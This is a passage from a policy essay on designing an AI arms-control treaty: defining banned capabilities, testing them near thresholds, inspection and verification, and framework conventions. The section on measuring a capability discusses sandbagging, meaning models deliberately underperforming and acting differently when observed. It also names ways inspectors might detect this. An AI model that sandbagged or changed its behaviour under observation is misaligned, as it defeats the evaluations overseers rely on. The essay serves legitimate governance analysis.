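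A treaty would need to do more than warn companies that the general ban goes further than the Annex. It could require every party to copy the ban into national law, and inspectors could reserve perhaps one evaluation in five for systems that nobody has declared. The OPCW took a similar step when it increased its inspections of plants making unlisted chemicals. Most evaluations of undeclared systems would find nothing, and some companies would complain that inspectors were wasting time on harmless products, but the evaluations would remind companies of the ban's wider scope.

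### Measuring a capability

Capability tests are less reliable than a chemist's check of a molecule against a schedule. The Future Society's participants suggested comparing what people can do alone, what they can do with an AI system and what the system can do alone. This would be a good basis for many entries, but testers could not ethically ask volunteers to make a real nerve agent and would have to use a harmless task of similar difficulty.

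The results would also be uncertain near a threshold. Suppose a Tier A entry applies to models that succeed in at least 20 per cent of attempts, and a model succeeds in 16 out of 100. Its true success rate could easily be between about 10 and 24 per cent, so the test does not settle whether the entry applies. Under a pure list, a company could lose a product that may have cost billions to develop because of such an uncertain result. Under the combined structure, the main consequence would be having to file a declaration and admit inspectors. Drafters can therefore accept a fairly rough test, and could require a declaration from any company whose result is close to the threshold.

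More attempts would reduce this kind of error, but they would not help if a model performs badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. According to The Future Society, researchers have already seen advanced systems behave differently when they detect that they are being observed. Inspectors could look for signs of sandbagging in a model's written reasoning, or train it further on the task to see whether its score jumps. These methods may miss a capable model that hides its abilities well. This possibility is the strongest reason to doubt any treaty based on capability tests, and the combined structure does not remove it.

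### Whether verification matters more

Some arms control experts would say that drafters should worry less about definitions and more about inspectors. The Soviet germ programme, which no inspector could check, supports this view. The draft *International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* makes verification a key part on the expectation that the parties will not trust one another.

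Strong legal powers may still go unused. No state has ever used its right under the chemical treaty to demand an inspection of another. Governments may hesitate to accuse another state on weak evidence, or fear that an inspection that found nothing would clear a guilty state.

AI inspections would have an extra difficulty, because an inspector can confirm that a company has deleted its copy of a model but not that no other copy exists. Inspectors could still do some useful checks, such as counting chips. The Future Society also describes cryptographic commitments, in which a developer makes a tamper-proof record of a system's capabilities and limits before releasing it, so that it can't quietly rewrite the record after an accident. But even an honest record of one model would not help inspectors find a second model on a secret server.

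The experts are right that if negotiators had time to improve either the definition or the inspections, but not both, they should choose the inspections. They cannot ignore the definition, though, because inspectors need to know which systems to look for and what would count as a breach, and the Annex would give inspectors a starting point.

### The case for using only one method

The arguments for a pure list are strongest where a system would be dangerous no matter who used it. The superintelligence agreement aims to prevent the development of systems that might escape human control and cause human extinction. A good purpose offers little protection against that risk, since a hospital could lose control of such a system just as an army could. The agreement's computing limits are also rules in Kaplow's sense, so officials could apply them many times with little effort.

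For capabilities of that kind, I think the supporters of a pure list are right. The illustrative clause would let a company keep a Tier A model for research. That is reasonable for a model that designs molecules, but reckless if merely running the model could be catastrophic. Governments that took this risk seriously could add such capabilities to paragraph 4, so that no purpose would excuse them. They would first have to agree on which capabilities are that dangerous and how to detect one safely before it appears. A computing limit would avoid the need for a test, but it would also ban some harmless large models.

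A pure purpose test needs no amendment when a new capability appears, and it gives evaders no threshold to stay just below. It also avoids publishing a guide for people who want a weapon, a concern that was one reason governments kept Novichoks off the schedules for so long. An AI annex would reveal less than a chemical formula does, because an entry such as "can design a pathogen" contains no instructions for building such a model. But the technical manual might have to stay partly confidential.

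A purpose test alone would also be easier to negotiate, because it needs no long annexes and no organization to run them. If the leading AI powers refused to accept any declarations or inspectors, a purpose test might be the most they would sign. It would give governments a shared standard for condemning a weapons-design model. But it would not cover the unplanned behaviour in paragraph 4, and it would leave outsiders to learn about secret programmes from accidents and defectors.

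### Framework conventions

Governments could also begin with a broad treaty, called a framework convention, and fill in the details later. Villalobos and Maas study this option for AI in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*. A framework convention sets general objectives and duties and usually creates a regular conference of the parties, which negotiates more specific treaties called protocols. The UN's climate convention is an example.

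This approach suits a subject on which governments only partly agree. It may also keep the United States and its allies in the same system as China and developing countries. Villalobos and Maas think the two groups might otherwise form rival systems. Negotiators can also learn more about the technology before they write the detailed rules, whereas a hurried treaty could lock in bad rules for decades.

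The main disadvantage is delay. The climate convention entered into force in 1994, its Kyoto Protocol in 2005 and the Paris Agreement in 2016. The two main protocols to the convention on biological diversity entered into force ten and twenty-one years after the convention did. The ozone treaties were an exception. The Montreal Protocol entered into force only four months after its parent convention, and governments had concluded the two agreements less than three years apart.

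Governments may also treat the minimum duties in a framework convention as all they have to do. Villalobos and Maas cite researchers who attribute slow cuts in emissions at least partly to the climate convention's lack of concrete duties. The same could happen if parties to an AI convention only had to "take appropriate measures" against dangerous systems.

The Council of Europe already has a framework convention on AI, opened for signature in September 2024, which covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Villalobos and Maas criticise its exceptions for private companies, national security, defence and work before deployment. A convention with those exceptions would probably not cover a defence ministry's weapons-design model or an accident during a company's tests.

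Villalobos and Maas recommend a hybrid convention that sets detailed duties from the start where states already agree and leaves the rest to protocols. The Basel Convention on hazardous waste did this, with detailed rules on transport and a later protocol on liability. They also suggest ways to prevent delay. The convention would name the protocols that states must negotiate, perhaps with deadlines, and would set up at least basic verification immediately. States could also make access to their markets depend on compliance. IDAIS supports a similar condition, with an international audit of whether a country's rules meet the global standard.

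In such a hybrid, the parent convention could contain all six paragraphs of the illustrative clause, a short Annex and the amendment procedure. Later protocols could cover compensation for victims, sharing the benefits of AI and more intrusive inspections. Putting only the purpose test in the parent convention and leaving the declarations for later would be a mistake. Governments did roughly this with biological weapons in 1972, and they are still negotiating over verification.

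Countries are under some political pressure to start quickly. On 24 November 2026 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called on them to develop an inclusive framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). A year is very short for negotiating a treaty with inspectors, but it might be enough to agree on a parent convention if the main AI powers wanted one. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor would have to keep up the pressure. Guterres had also wanted negotiations on autonomous weapons to begin by 2026, and governments missed that deadline.
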